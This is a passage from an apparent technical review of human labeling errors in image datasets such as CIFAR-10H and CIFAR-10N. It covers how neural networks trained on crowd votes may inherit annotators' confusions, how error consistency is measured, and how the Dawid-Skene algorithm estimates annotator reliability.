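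The votes alone are not enough to separate $\pi$ from $T$. With ten classes, the vote shares for an image give nine independent numbers, but $\pi$ has nine unknowns and $T$ has ninety. Any set of votes is therefore consistent both with annotators making no mistakes and with every dissenting vote being an error.

$T$ also includes behavior that few people would call a mistake, such as always picking the more likely class. If an animal has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, and everyone votes "cat", the formula gives this result only if annotators call every dog that looks like this a cat.

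### Three images with split votes

The table applies the formula to three images. The last two columns give the expected cross-entropy to the true class, first for the best possible prediction and then for a network that reproduces the votes exactly.

| Image | Careful observer's belief | Annotators' mistakes | Training target | Lowest possible loss | Loss when matching the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
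| Blurred animal that nobody could identify | 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog | None | 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Identifiable cat | Certainly a cat | 40% say "dog" | 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog | 0 | 0.51 |
| Identifiable deer | Certainly a deer | 60% say "horse" | 0.4 deer, 0.6 horse | 0 | 0.92 |

The blurred animal and the identifiable cat have the same target, so training treats them identically. A confidence of 0.6 is right for the blurred animal. The network still predicts the right class for the cat, but all of the loss on that image is avoidable.

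For the deer, the network predicts the wrong class and has a loss of $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, but its KL divergence from the human votes is zero. Over a hundred such deer, its accuracy against the recorded class is zero, yet it is perfectly calibrated to human labels, because it predicts "horse" with confidence 0.6 and 60% of the votes are for "horse".

Majority labels would correct the cat image's training target by discarding the 40% of votes that were wrong. They would make the deer image's target worse by giving "horse" a probability of 1, and they would leave no uncertainty in the target for the blurred animal, even though the image is unclear. Someone who knew which kind of image each one was could handle it correctly, but the votes don't contain that information.

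Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how well noisy labels preserve the right answer. Their relative signal strength compares the lead of the top class in the votes with its lead in the careful observer's belief:

$$\min_j \frac{\max_i p_i - p_j}{\max_i \pi_i - \pi_j}$$

Here $p$ stands for the vote shares, and a ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite. The blurred animal scores 1, since the votes match the belief. The cat scores 0.2, because the lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. The deer scores 0, as does any image on which the votes favor the wrong class.

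These scores affect how much data a learner needs. The part of Zhu and colleagues' error bound that shrinks with more training examples is inversely proportional to the signal strength and to the square root of the number of examples. Images like the cat therefore need about 25 times as many examples as images like the blurred animal for the same guarantee. No number of examples is enough for images like the deer, because any method that learns from the noisy labels alone will, on some ten-class problem, have an extra error rate of at least 0.9 times the share of such images.

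### Why more annotators do not help

Collecting more votes reduces only sampling error. If a share $p$ of all possible annotators would choose a class, the share in a sample of $n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Suppose 30% of people would call a certain deer a horse, although a careful observer would be sure that it is a deer. The standard error of the "horse" share is 0.187 with six votes, about the number that Pavlovic and colleagues collected per digit, and 0.064 with 51 votes, the average for CIFAR-10H.

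Both samples scatter around 0.3, but the right value is 0. Combining this bias with the sampling error gives a typical error of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.187^2} \approx 0.35$ with six votes and 0.31 with 51, and it approaches 0.30 as the number of votes grows.

When most people would mislabel an image, adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. If 60% of people take a deer for a horse, the majority label is "horse" about 65% of the time with three annotators and about 93% of the time with 51.

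*Data Annotation as Measurement* uses the social sciences' distinction between reliability (repeating a measurement gives the same result) and validity (the result is correct). Annotators who all misunderstand a concept in the same way produce reliable but invalid labels. Most of the annotation managers in the paper's ten interviews knew that agreement does not imply correctness, but still tried to reach high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it.

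### Slips flatten predictions, confusions spread

Slips do limited harm. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other $K - 1$ classes, the formula of Oyen and colleagues becomes

$$p_{\text{hum}}(k \mid x) = \left(1 - \frac{K\epsilon}{K-1}\right)\pi_k(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}$$

With ten classes and 5% slips spread evenly among the wrong classes, a class that deserves a probability of 1 gets 0.95, and each of the others gets about 0.006. Label smoothing produces the same target at a strength of about 0.056. Slips therefore move every prediction slightly towards an even spread, but they don't change the order of the classes until nine labels in ten are wrong. If all the wrong labels for one class go to a single other class, the order can change once half the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that only evenly spread errors are sure to preserve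 the top class whatever probabilities a careful observer would assign.

An accidental click on one image provides no information about how other images are labeled, so the network can fit the wrong label only by memorizing that image.

Systematic confusions are different because they can be predicted from the image. If annotators tend to mistake deer without antlers for horses, most such images in the training set will have many votes for "horse". The network can then lower its loss on these images by learning to associate the outline of these deer with "horse", as it would learn any genuine feature of horses. It then also predicts "horse" for new images of such deer that no annotator has seen.

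Oyen and colleagues used artificial data to test how much the location of label errors matters. Each example was a point on a plane and belonged to one of ten classes. A small neural network tolerated evenly spread errors almost up to the theoretical limit. But when the errors fell on the points furthest from any class boundary, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. These errors create a false boundary in the middle of a class. People presumably make fewer mistakes on the clearest images, so this is a worst case rather than a model of human error.

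The human labels for CIFAR-10's training images suggest that real errors are more harmful than artificial ones. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) suggests that they should be less harmful. It argues that real errors usually lie near the boundary between classes, so a network that fits them moves the boundary only slightly.

### The CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N datasets

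Jiaheng Wei and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10N in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* to study ordinary human errors, so they interfered with their annotators as little as possible. Three workers labeled each of the 50,000 training images, in tasks of ten images, for $0.03 per task and a possible bonus. The researchers used no practice rounds or attention checks. They rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern and accepted workers with an accuracy below 60%.

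About 18% of the CIFAR-10N labels differ from the recorded class, compared with roughly 5% in CIFAR-10H. Workers on both datasets spent about 4.7 seconds per image, so haste alone doesn't explain the difference. The CIFAR-10H annotators earned two and a half times as much per image before bonuses, and they saw enlarged pictures, while the CIFAR-10N workers apparently saw the originals. Since careful annotators disagreed with the recorded class only about 5% of the time on the same kind of photograph, most of the 18% probably reflects poor viewing conditions, carelessness or confusion rather than images that nobody could classify.

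Some errors are slips or careless answers. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches, so no batch should be much harder than another. Yet about 13% of the labels were wrong in the best batch and 25% in the worst. The researchers suspect that more workers submitted careless answers in the worst batch. Taking the majority of each image's three labels removed most of the difference, leaving 7.1% wrong in the best batch and 10.8% in the worst.

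Other errors cluster on particular images. A majority label can be wrong only if at least two of the three workers are wrong. If mistakes in the best batch had fallen on images at random, 4.9% of the images would have received two or more wrong labels. The majority label was wrong on 7.1%, so workers must have tended to get the same images wrong.

Workers also confuse some pairs of classes more often than others. Wei and colleagues report that workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other about 25% to 30% of the time. They mistook animals mostly for other animals, and their remaining errors were spread thinly over all the classes. A mixture of systematic confusions and slips would produce roughly this pattern.

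CIFAR-100N covers the same number of images in 100 finer classes, with one label each. Workers chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, and could consult an example picture of every class. Even so, 40% of the labels differ from the recorded class, and 26% fall in the wrong broad group. Workers mistook about 20% of snakes for worms or worms for snakes. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, errors like the one on the deer were so frequent that a wrong class was the most common answer across all images of the class.

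### Whether human errors depend on the image

People who confuse deer with horses could mislabel every deer at the same rate or only deer that look a certain way. Wei and colleagues tested this by sorting the images of each class into five clusters, using the features of a network trained on the recorded classes. They then compared the errors in each cluster with those in an artificial dataset that had the same average confusion matrix, but where errors were assigned without regard to the individual image.

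The human errors varied between clusters much more than the artificial ones did, with an overall p-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$. This p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the researchers repeated the measurement ten times on slightly altered versions of the same images, with the same labels, so the repetitions are not independent. When classes were examined separately, the difference was significant for every CIFAR-10N class except automobiles, but for only about half of the CIFAR-100N classes.

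The test shows that a picture's features help predict whether people will mislabel it, but not why they do. Workers would also choose other classes more often for blurred images, where doubt is legitimate. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compares several kinds of artificial noise with the votes in CIFAR-10H. Of the noise generated by corrupting images, the noise from mild corruptions was generally closest to the human label distributions. This is consistent with lost detail causing much of the disagreement, but lost detail can make an image truly ambiguous or only make a recognizable animal easier to misread.

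### How networks learn human errors

Wei and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network on human labels and on artificial labels with the same average confusion matrix. They measured accuracy against the recorded classes on the standard test set. The network reached 92.9% when trained on the recorded classes.

| Training labels | Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
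|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker's label | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Majority voting halved the number of wrong labels, but the remaining errors lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for the same number of artificial errors. That drop was nearly as large as the one caused by artificial errors on 40% of the images. The remaining errors were those where several workers had chosen the same wrong label, and these are the hardest for a network to avoid learning.

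Human errors do not always do more damage than artificial ones. Two training methods designed for noisy labels did about as well on both kinds, or slightly better on human errors. On CIFAR-100N, the gap between the two was only 1.2 points even with ordinary training, perhaps because the errors in many of its classes do not depend on the image.

Wei and colleagues also counted an image as memorized when the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. The network reached this level more readily on images with wrong human labels than on those with wrong artificial labels. *AlleNoise* (2024) reports that text models also memorized real labeling errors more than synthetic ones.

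High confidence on a training image can arise in two ways. The network may have stored that one label, or it may have learned a general pattern that also fits the image. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated these on CIFAR-10N with a stricter measure of memorization:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training set}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

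Here $h(x_i)$ is the class a trained network predicts for image $i$, and $y_i$ is the label in the dataset. To estimate both probabilities, they chose a set of images containing the wrongly labeled ones and an equal number of correctly labeled ones. They then trained 1,500 networks, leaving a random 30% of this set out of the training data for each network.

More of the artificial errors than of the human errors had low scores on this measure, which surprised the researchers. They found the reason by looking at the score's two probabilities separately. Networks often failed to reproduce an artificial error even when it was in the training set, so both probabilities were low. Both were high more often for human errors. In those cases, networks predicted the same wrong class the worker had chosen, even without having trained on the image.

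Lim and colleagues then examined the human errors for which both probabilities exceeded 0.6, using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to find similar images. Many of the errors formed tight groups within a class. A group of deer mostly had the label "horse", and a group of airplanes mostly had "ship" or "bird". The researchers also created artificial errors in 35% of CIFAR-10's labels. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9 points lower when these errors were in tight groups than when they were near class boundaries. If human errors were all near boundaries, *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* might be right that they do little harm, but Lim and colleagues found both tight groups and errors near boundaries in the human labels.

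*Laplace Sample Information* (2025) estimates how much unique information each image and its label contribute to a network's weights. On CIFAR-10N, images with wrong majority labels contributed more than correctly labeled ones, but less than images with random labels. Shared mistakes would produce this result. If the training set already contains many deer labeled "horse", another one adds little information, whereas a deer labeled "airplane" adds more because it fits no pattern.

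Zhu and colleagues got a much more reassuring result when they trained only a linear classifier on fixed DINOv2 features, using the CIFAR-10N labels without correction. Accuracy was 98.7% to 98.8% with a single worker's label per image, and 95.7% with the deliberately bad set, in which 40% of labels are wrong. Even with that set, they estimate that a wrong class becomes the most likely answer on at most about 4% of images.

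One reason may be that a linear classifier has too few parameters to single out a small group of misread deer within a class. The features were also learned without labels, so they cannot reflect the workers' errors. But accuracy depends only on the class with the highest probability. If 40% of people call a certain kind of cat a dog, a classifier can get every such cat right and still give "dog" a probability of 0.4. The estimate of 4% is also a conjecture, since it uses the outputs of two trained classifiers in place of the true probabilities.

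### By which standard a label is wrong

All of these error rates count a label as wrong when it differs from the recorded class. CIFAR-10's creators collected photographs by searching for a term such as "deer", which became the recorded class. They then shrank the photographs and paid students to reject those that did not belong. The recorded class can therefore reflect details that were lost in shrinking. If the recorded class of the blurred animal in the earlier table is cat, 40% of its labels count as errors, although no annotator could have done better.

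The recorded class can also be too narrow. Many CIFAR-100 photographs of flatfish show a man holding the fish, and workers often chose "man". CIFAR-100N counts that label as noise, although it describes something in the picture. Some of the deer that workers labeled "horse" look like moose, and Lim and colleagues suggest that they may not belong in the dataset's deer class. Zoologists classify moose as deer, however, so the recorded class would be correct.

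A second standard is what the pixels support, which is how the decomposition defines $\pi$. A third is consensus, under which the most common answer is correct by definition. The three can lead to different judgments of the same votes. Suppose 70% of readers see a handwritten 7 as a 1, and half of all digits with this shape come from people who meant a 7. The table shows how the readers, and a network that reproduces their votes, would fare under each standard.

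| Standard | Right answer | Verdict on the readers | Expected loss of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded class (the writer's intention) | 7 | 70% are wrong | 1.20 |
| What the pixels support | Even odds of 7 and 1 | "1" gets 20 points too many votes | 0.78 |
| Consensus | 1 | 30% are wrong | 0.36 |

MNIST's original labels follow the first standard, and the majority labels that Pavlovic and colleagues collected follow the third. The standard that matters depends on the use. A bank that reads handwritten checks needs to know what the writer meant. A designer testing whether a typeface is legible needs to know what people see.

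Consensus is the least useful standard for judging whether networks inherit human confusions, because it counts every majority error as correct. If 60% of people call a deer a horse, the consensus label is "horse", and a network that agrees with them appears to make no mistake. The recorded class can expose such an error, but it also counts justified doubt as error. The pixel standard avoids both problems, but it requires an estimate of what a careful observer would believe.

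That estimate does not always have to be complete. *Data Annotation as Measurement* gives the example of an annotator who labels a photographed tree as a strawberry. The label is clearly wrong even if nobody knows the species of the tree. Similarly, "frog" is a wrong label for a dark shape against the sky, even when nobody can tell whether it is a bird or an airplane.

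## Whether trained models make human mistakes

If many annotators mistake a certain kind of deer for a horse, a network trained on their labels can learn the same error. Only experiments can establish how often this happens. Copying human mistakes is a defect in a network meant to identify animals, but it is sometimes the aim. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could use a model of people's errors to predict what nearby drivers will do.

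### Three kinds of resemblance

A network can resemble people in its probabilities, its second choices or its mistakes. Suppose a photo shows a deer, and 70% of annotators label it "deer", 20% "horse" and 10% "dog". A network that outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for these labels matches the annotators' probabilities. One that outputs 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 matches their second choice, "horse", but not their probabilities. Neither network makes a mistake, because both choose "deer". A network would share a human mistake only if it chose "horse" for an identifiable deer that people also called a horse.

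Most experiments on CIFAR-10H measure how closely a model's probabilities match the human votes, and training on those votes improves the match. High accuracy alone does not produce a close match. Among Peterson and colleagues' eight networks, Shake-Shake had the lowest loss against the recorded class before fine-tuning, but only the fourth lowest against the human votes.

Peterson and colleagues measured second choices with second-best accuracy. They don't define it explicitly, but it is presumably the share of held-out images on which the network's second most probable class is also people's second most common answer. Networks trained on votes scored about 5% better than networks trained on recorded classes. The measure is hard to apply to much of CIFAR-10H because about a third of the images have a unanimous vote, and so no second choice, and on many others one or two stray clicks decide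 which class comes second. A network that matches people's second choice has also usually learned something sensible, such as that "dog" is a good alternative to "cat".

Battleday and colleagues tried to predict the CIFAR-10H votes. They took image features from several machine-learning methods, including deep networks, and used them in psychological models of how people categorize objects. Rich features combined with flexible psychological models predicted people's choices best. The features therefore contain information about which images people disagree on, which a network could use to learn human confusions. But people make few errors on CIFAR-10H, so a model can predict the votes well overall without predicting the errors.

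### Error consistency

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, measure shared mistakes with error consistency. For each image, they record whether each of two observers chose the right class. They then apply Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

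Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

Suppose two observers each get 90% of images right, and on 90% of images they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on a fraction $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$ of images, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. Over 1,000 images, each observer makes 100 errors, and they share 50 of them, compared with 10 expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a kappa of 1 means the observers err on exactly the same images.

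According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), if two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the probability that one copies the other's response, assuming their other responses are independent. A kappa of 0.44 would result if one observer copied the other 44% of the time.

That interpretation fails when accuracies differ. Suppose a person is right on 90% of images, a network is right on 99%, and the person gets every image wrong that the network gets wrong. Kappa is only 0.17, because the person also makes many errors that the network doesn't. If one observer is perfect and the other is not, kappa is always 0. A low kappa between people and a very accurate network may therefore reflect the network's accuracy more than the kind of mistakes it makes.

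Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls a deer a horse and a network calls it a frog, the measure counts this as a shared error. Two observers who have to guess at the same blurred images will also often both miss the recorded class, which raises kappa even though neither learned its errors from the other. To show that a network learned its errors from annotators, researchers would need to compare it with one that was not trained on the annotators' labels.

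### Classifiers trained on hurried labels

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, examined mistakes on CIFAR-10N, which has three hurried labels per image. They trained thirteen classifiers on the human labels of 40,000 images and tested them on the other 10,000. The classifiers matched the recorded class on 84.5% to 90.0% of the test images. The three sets of human labels matched it on only 81.9% to 82.8%, so every classifier was more accurate than the labels it learned from. This can happen because slips follow no pattern that a classifier could apply to new images.

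Liu and colleagues then counted how often two labelers, human or machine, chose the same wrong class. Pairs of classifiers shared wrong answers far more often than a classifier and a set of human labels did. Even when the classifiers were trained on different sets of human labels or had different network designs, they resembled one another more than they resembled people. The researchers conclude that people and machines make significantly different mistakes.

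However, two sets of human labels did not share many mistakes either. A test in the paper's appendix found no significant difference between how often a classifier repeated a human mistake and how often a second set of human labels did ($p = 0.97$). The classifiers are unusually similar to one another, but this test did not show that they resemble people less than people resemble each other.

The published accuracies allow a rough calculation of error consistency. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy was right on 85.0% of images, and one set of human labels was right on 81.9%. At least one of the two was right on 95.8%, so both were wrong on 4.2%, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. The table shows this pair and others. In co-teaching, two networks select probably correct labels for each other during training.

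| Pair of observers | Both wrong | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network and one set of human labels | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary network and the majority of three labels | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Co-teaching and the majority of three labels | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.12 |
| Ordinary network and co-teaching | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Two sets of human labels | 4.2% to 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.08 to 0.16 |

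The last row is a range because the published error rates of CIFAR-10N do not determine the overlap exactly. Each image has three labels. Per 100 images, about 53 labels are wrong, and 40 images have at least one wrong label. The overlap is smallest if no image has three wrong labels, and largest if the majority label is wrong whenever two or more labels are. The kappa of 0.10 between the network and one set of human labels is within this range, which agrees with the test in the appendix.

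Each set of human labels combines the work of many people, so this comparison can't show whether a network resembles any individual. The labels also contain many slips that nobody else would repeat. Taking the majority of three labels removes some of these slips and raises the network's kappa from 0.10 to 0.14.

The majority label was wrong on 9.0% of images, and both networks were about twice as likely to misclassify these images as an average image. The ordinary network misclassified about 32% of them, compared with 15% of all images, and the network trained by co-teaching misclassified about 21%, compared with 10% of all images. The ordinary network still got about two thirds of them right, and the published figures don't show whether it chose the same wrong class as the annotators on the rest.

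Because humans and networks make different mistakes, combining their answers can improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced the ordinary network's least confident answers with human labels, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.1%. Replacing them with the best partner network's answers raised it only to 87.3%, although several of the available networks were more accurate than the human labels.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether people and machines find the same images hard. In a linear fit, the accuracy of the human labels rose by only 0.11 as the classifiers' confidence rose from 0 to 1. For the classifiers' own accuracy, the fit had a slope of exactly 1.00 and an intercept of zero, which suggests that the researchers had in effect compared that accuracy with itself. Both people and classifiers did worse on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about more. Slips may partly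 explain why human accuracy varied so little with the classifiers' confidence. If a careless worker is as likely to misclick on an easy image as on a hard one, the accuracy of single labels will vary little with any measure of difficulty.

Liu and colleagues trained on one-hot labels, so their results do not directly test training on label distributions. Twelve of their thirteen methods are designed to resist wrong labels, and a method that does this successfully should not be expected to reproduce annotators' errors. The remaining method, an ordinary network, has no such protection, so it provides the study's best evidence on whether networks learn errors from their labels.

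Other experiments on CIFAR-10N give stronger evidence that some trained models make human mistakes. Wei and colleagues' network made roughly twice as many errors when trained on one worker's labels instead of the recorded classes. Lim and colleagues found networks that repeated workers' mistakes on images outside the training set. A network trained on the recorded classes might have made some of those mistakes too, but the groups of similar deer labeled "horse" make it plausible that the networks learned the confusion from the workers' labels.

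### Networks that never learned from human votes

People and networks can show similar confusions without the network learning them from people. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's own labels with annotators who picked the main object in each of 10,000 photographs. It grouped the 1,000 classes into 11 broad ones and tabulated which groups the annotators and the network confused. Both often confused groups that are barely related in meaning.

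The shared confusions came from the photographs. More than a fifth of them show objects from two or more classes, and the groups that people and the network confused were often ones that appear in the same picture. If a photograph shows a soldier in a spiked helmet, the ImageNet label may be the helmet while an annotator picks the uniform. A network that also predicts "military uniform" has identified a real object in the picture rather than inherited a human misperception.

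Within the broad groups, people were more confused than the network, especially by fine distinctions such as dog breeds. This is expected, since the annotators were untrained and saw some of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds, while the network had learned from many labeled examples of each breed.

Tsipras and colleagues also had annotators choose from a shortlist, to spare them a list of 1,000 classes. The shortlist was drawn from ImageNet's label and the top five guesses of ten networks, so when an annotator disagreed with ImageNet, the answer was nearly always one of the networks' guesses. This made people and networks look more alike than they would have if annotators had chosen freely.

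A more basic limitation of confusion matrices is that they don't show which images were misclassified. If a person and a network each label 10% of deer as horses, but mislabel different deer, their matrices show the same rate for that confusion even though they share none of those mistakes. Finding shared mistakes requires comparing their labels image by image.

Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors that people and 52 neural networks made on the same images. In a laboratory, 90 people sorted pictures into 16 classes, such as chair, dog and airplane, over 85,120 trials. The pictures were sketches, silhouettes, or photographs with noise, blur and other distortions, and each appeared for a fifth of a second before a pattern replaced it. The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the distortions, but people's errors were more similar to one another's than to any network's.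 The networks made very similar errors to one another, even when their training methods were very different. In many cases, networks trained on far more images made more human-like errors.

The human errors in this experiment came from distorted pictures and very short viewing times, so they may differ from those of a crowd worker who can inspect a small photograph for as long as needed. Tight laboratory control also makes people more consistent with each other. The kappa between two observers was typically about 0.39, several times the kappa between two sets of labels in CIFAR-10N.

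A more recent study changed what networks learn while keeping their design and training data the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used joint energy-based models, in which the class scores have two functions. The softmax turns them into class probabilities as usual, and their overall size indicates how plausible the image itself is:

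$$p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

A setting $\alpha$ divides the training between classifying images, the only task at $\alpha = 0$, and learning what images look like, the only task at $\alpha = 1$. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted the CIFAR-10H votes best at $\alpha = 0.8$, although their only labels were the recorded classes. Training can therefore bring a network's probabilities closer to human votes without using any such votes.

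For mistakes on distorted photographs, the best setting was lower, at around 0.5 to 0.6, so the setting that gives the most human probabilities may not give the most human errors. The comparison is loose because Chang Ortega and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet for the distorted photographs. Their human ceiling for the votes is also doubtful. They set it at 0.55, the cross-entropy between separate groups of people, but Peterson and colleagues' fine-tuned networks did better, at 0.26 to 0.35.

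### How much weight kappa can bear

Small differences in error consistency mean little. Klein and colleagues recomputed Geirhos and colleagues' results on thousands of random resamples of the data. The gap between people and networks remained, but no network's confidence interval was clearly separate from those of its neighbors in the ranking. On average, a resample kept about 94% of pairs of networks in their original order. (The paper's figure of 88% is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched.) Several earlier studies, including the one that introduced LAION-C, a benchmark of distorted images, had reported error consistency without confidence intervals.

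Estimates of kappa are very uncertain because they depend on relatively few errors. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the whole difference between people and machines in Geirhos and colleagues' study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and warn against accuracy above 90%.

CIFAR-10H has enough images but is too easy, since individual annotators averaged 95% accuracy. Researchers could instead select images that people classify correctly about half the time. On such a set, kappa equals the share of human responses that a network appears to copy, regardless of the network's accuracy.

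The human–machine gap also appears with a measure that does not count errors. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys and the internal activity of 43 networks. They estimated how strongly each monkey's or network's activity favoured one class over another on each image, then correlated these estimates between pairs. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a network. The monkey–network correlation was lower for networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet. Networks were no more similar to one another than the two monkeys were, so the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks are unusually similar to one another may depend on the measure. Two monkeys are a very small sample, and their brain activity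 is only indirect evidence about human mistakes.

### Matching the votes without sharing the mistakes

A network can reproduce people's probabilities almost perfectly and make none of their mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 identifiable photographs of deer, everyone says "deer" for 900, 20% of people say "horse" for another 90, and 60% say "horse" for the last ten. An average annotator makes 24 mistakes, 18 on the 90 photographs and six on the ten. The table compares four networks with this annotator.

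| Network's output | KL divergence from votes | Network's mistakes | Mistakes shared with the annotator | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact vote shares | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.34 |
| The vote shares, but with "deer" at 0.6 on the last ten | 0.0008 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 for the majority label | 0.059 | 10 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 for "deer" | 0.069 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks in the first two rows have almost the same KL divergence, but one makes every majority mistake and the other makes none. The divergence barely differs because moving the probability of "deer" from 0.4 to 0.6 is a small change and affects only one image in a hundred. The soft-label network in *Same Target, Different Basins* had an average KL divergence of 0.356, hundreds of times the difference between these two rows. We can't tell from an average that large whether the network would give "deer" a probability above or below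 0.5 for the deer that fool most people.

A network can also match human votes poorly and still make human mistakes. The network in the third row fits the votes badly because it is far too confident, yet it makes exactly the same mistakes as the network that reproduces the votes. A poor match to human probabilities therefore does not show that a network has avoided human mistakes, and majority labels can pass on those mistakes as effectively as label distributions.

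The table also shows why a network that copies the votes perfectly still doesn't behave like a person. An annotator shown one of the 90 photographs answers "horse" a fifth of the time. The network always gives the most probable class, which here is "deer", so it assigns the minority's mistaken answer a probability of 0.2 but never gives it. The mistake would reappear if a developer sampled the network's answers instead of taking the top class, or used its probabilities as training targets for another network.

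Real networks also make many mistakes of their own. The soft-label network in *Same Target, Different Basins* was wrong on about 13% of held-out images, while an average CIFAR-10H annotator is wrong on about 5%. Even if the network had repeated every mistake an annotator made, those would be less than 40% of its errors. Kappa can therefore be low even when a network inherits all of an annotator's mistakes, because the network also makes errors from having too little training data.

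### What a direct test would compare

To settle whether label distributions teach a network human mistakes, researchers would compare two networks with the same design and training images, one trained on label distributions and the other on recorded classes. They would test both on identifiable images that most people get wrong, and count how often each network chooses the same wrong class as people. If the network trained on label distributions does so more often, it has learned the mistake from people's votes. The other network is needed because any classifier might mistake a deer without antlers for a horse, even if it wasn't trained on those votes.

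Peterson and colleagues trained both kinds of network but did not report this comparison. They could have made it, because their ten training runs together gave a prediction for every image by a network that had not trained on it. Their overall accuracy figures cannot replace the comparison. Training on votes raised accuracy by about a percentage point, but the majority vote is wrong on so few images that a network could repeat all of its mistakes and still be more accurate overall.

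The experiment by Pavlovic and colleagues on blended digits comes closest to testing whether trained models make human mistakes. Training LeNet on human soft labels instead of generated ones moved its predictions towards people's reading of the disputed digits and away from the original reading. It is unclear whether LeNet also learned human mistakes, because the generated labels came from an existing classifier and a blend of two digits may have no correct answer.

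For photographs, CIFAR-10N offers far more test cases than CIFAR-10H. Its majority label differs from the recorded class on about 4,500 of its 50,000 images (9%). Three votes per image give only a crude label distribution, but researchers could still use them to train one network on vote shares and another on majority labels, and compare both with a third trained on recorded classes. They would also have to inspect the 4,500 images and remove those that are too blurred to identify or have the wrong recorded class.

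## Estimating annotator errors with statistical models

When several people have labeled each image, statistical models can help estimate which labels are mistakes. The votes on a single image don't show how much of the disagreement comes from real ambiguity and how much from error. But each annotator labels many images, and someone who often contradicts the others on easy images is probably unreliable on hard ones too. The models use these patterns to estimate how often each annotator errs, and weight the votes accordingly.

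### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Most of these models derive from an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every image has one true class, which nobody observes, and that every annotator has a fixed confusion matrix. Annotator $a$ gives label $j$ to an image of class $k$ with probability $T^{(a)}_{kj}$, whatever the image looks like. The algorithm also assumes that annotators err independently given the true class. These assumptions make the problem solvable because the model needs one matrix per annotator instead of one per image.

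The algorithm alternates between two estimates. It first uses the matrices to compute the probability $r_{ik}$ that image $i$ belongs to class $k$:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{w_k \prod_a T^{(a)}_{k,\ell_{ia}}}{\sum_m w_m \prod_a T^{(a)}_{m,\ell_{ia}}}$$

Here $\ell_{ia}$ is the label that annotator $a$ gave the image, $w_k$ is the share of all images in class $k$, and the products run over the annotators who labeled the image. The algorithm then uses these probabilities to update each matrix:

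$$T^{(a)}_{kj} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, \ell_{ia} = j} r_{ik}}{\sum_i r_{ik}}$$

This is how often annotator $a$ answered $j$ on images of class $k$, with each image weighted by its probability of being in that class. The algorithm usually starts from the majority labels or vote shares and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl label the same 100 images, half cats and half dogs, and mistake each animal for the other equally often. They are unanimous on 45 images. Ann is the odd one out on 5, Bob on 10 and Carl on 40, so their accuracies against the majority label are 95%, 90% and 60%. On one image, Ann says "cat" and the other two say "dog". The probability of these votes is $0.95 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.038$ if the image shows a cat and $0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.027$ if it shows a dog. Ann's vote therefore outweighs the other two, and the probability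 of a cat is 0.58. In the next update, Carl's estimated accuracy drops to 55% and the probability of a cat rises to 0.66.

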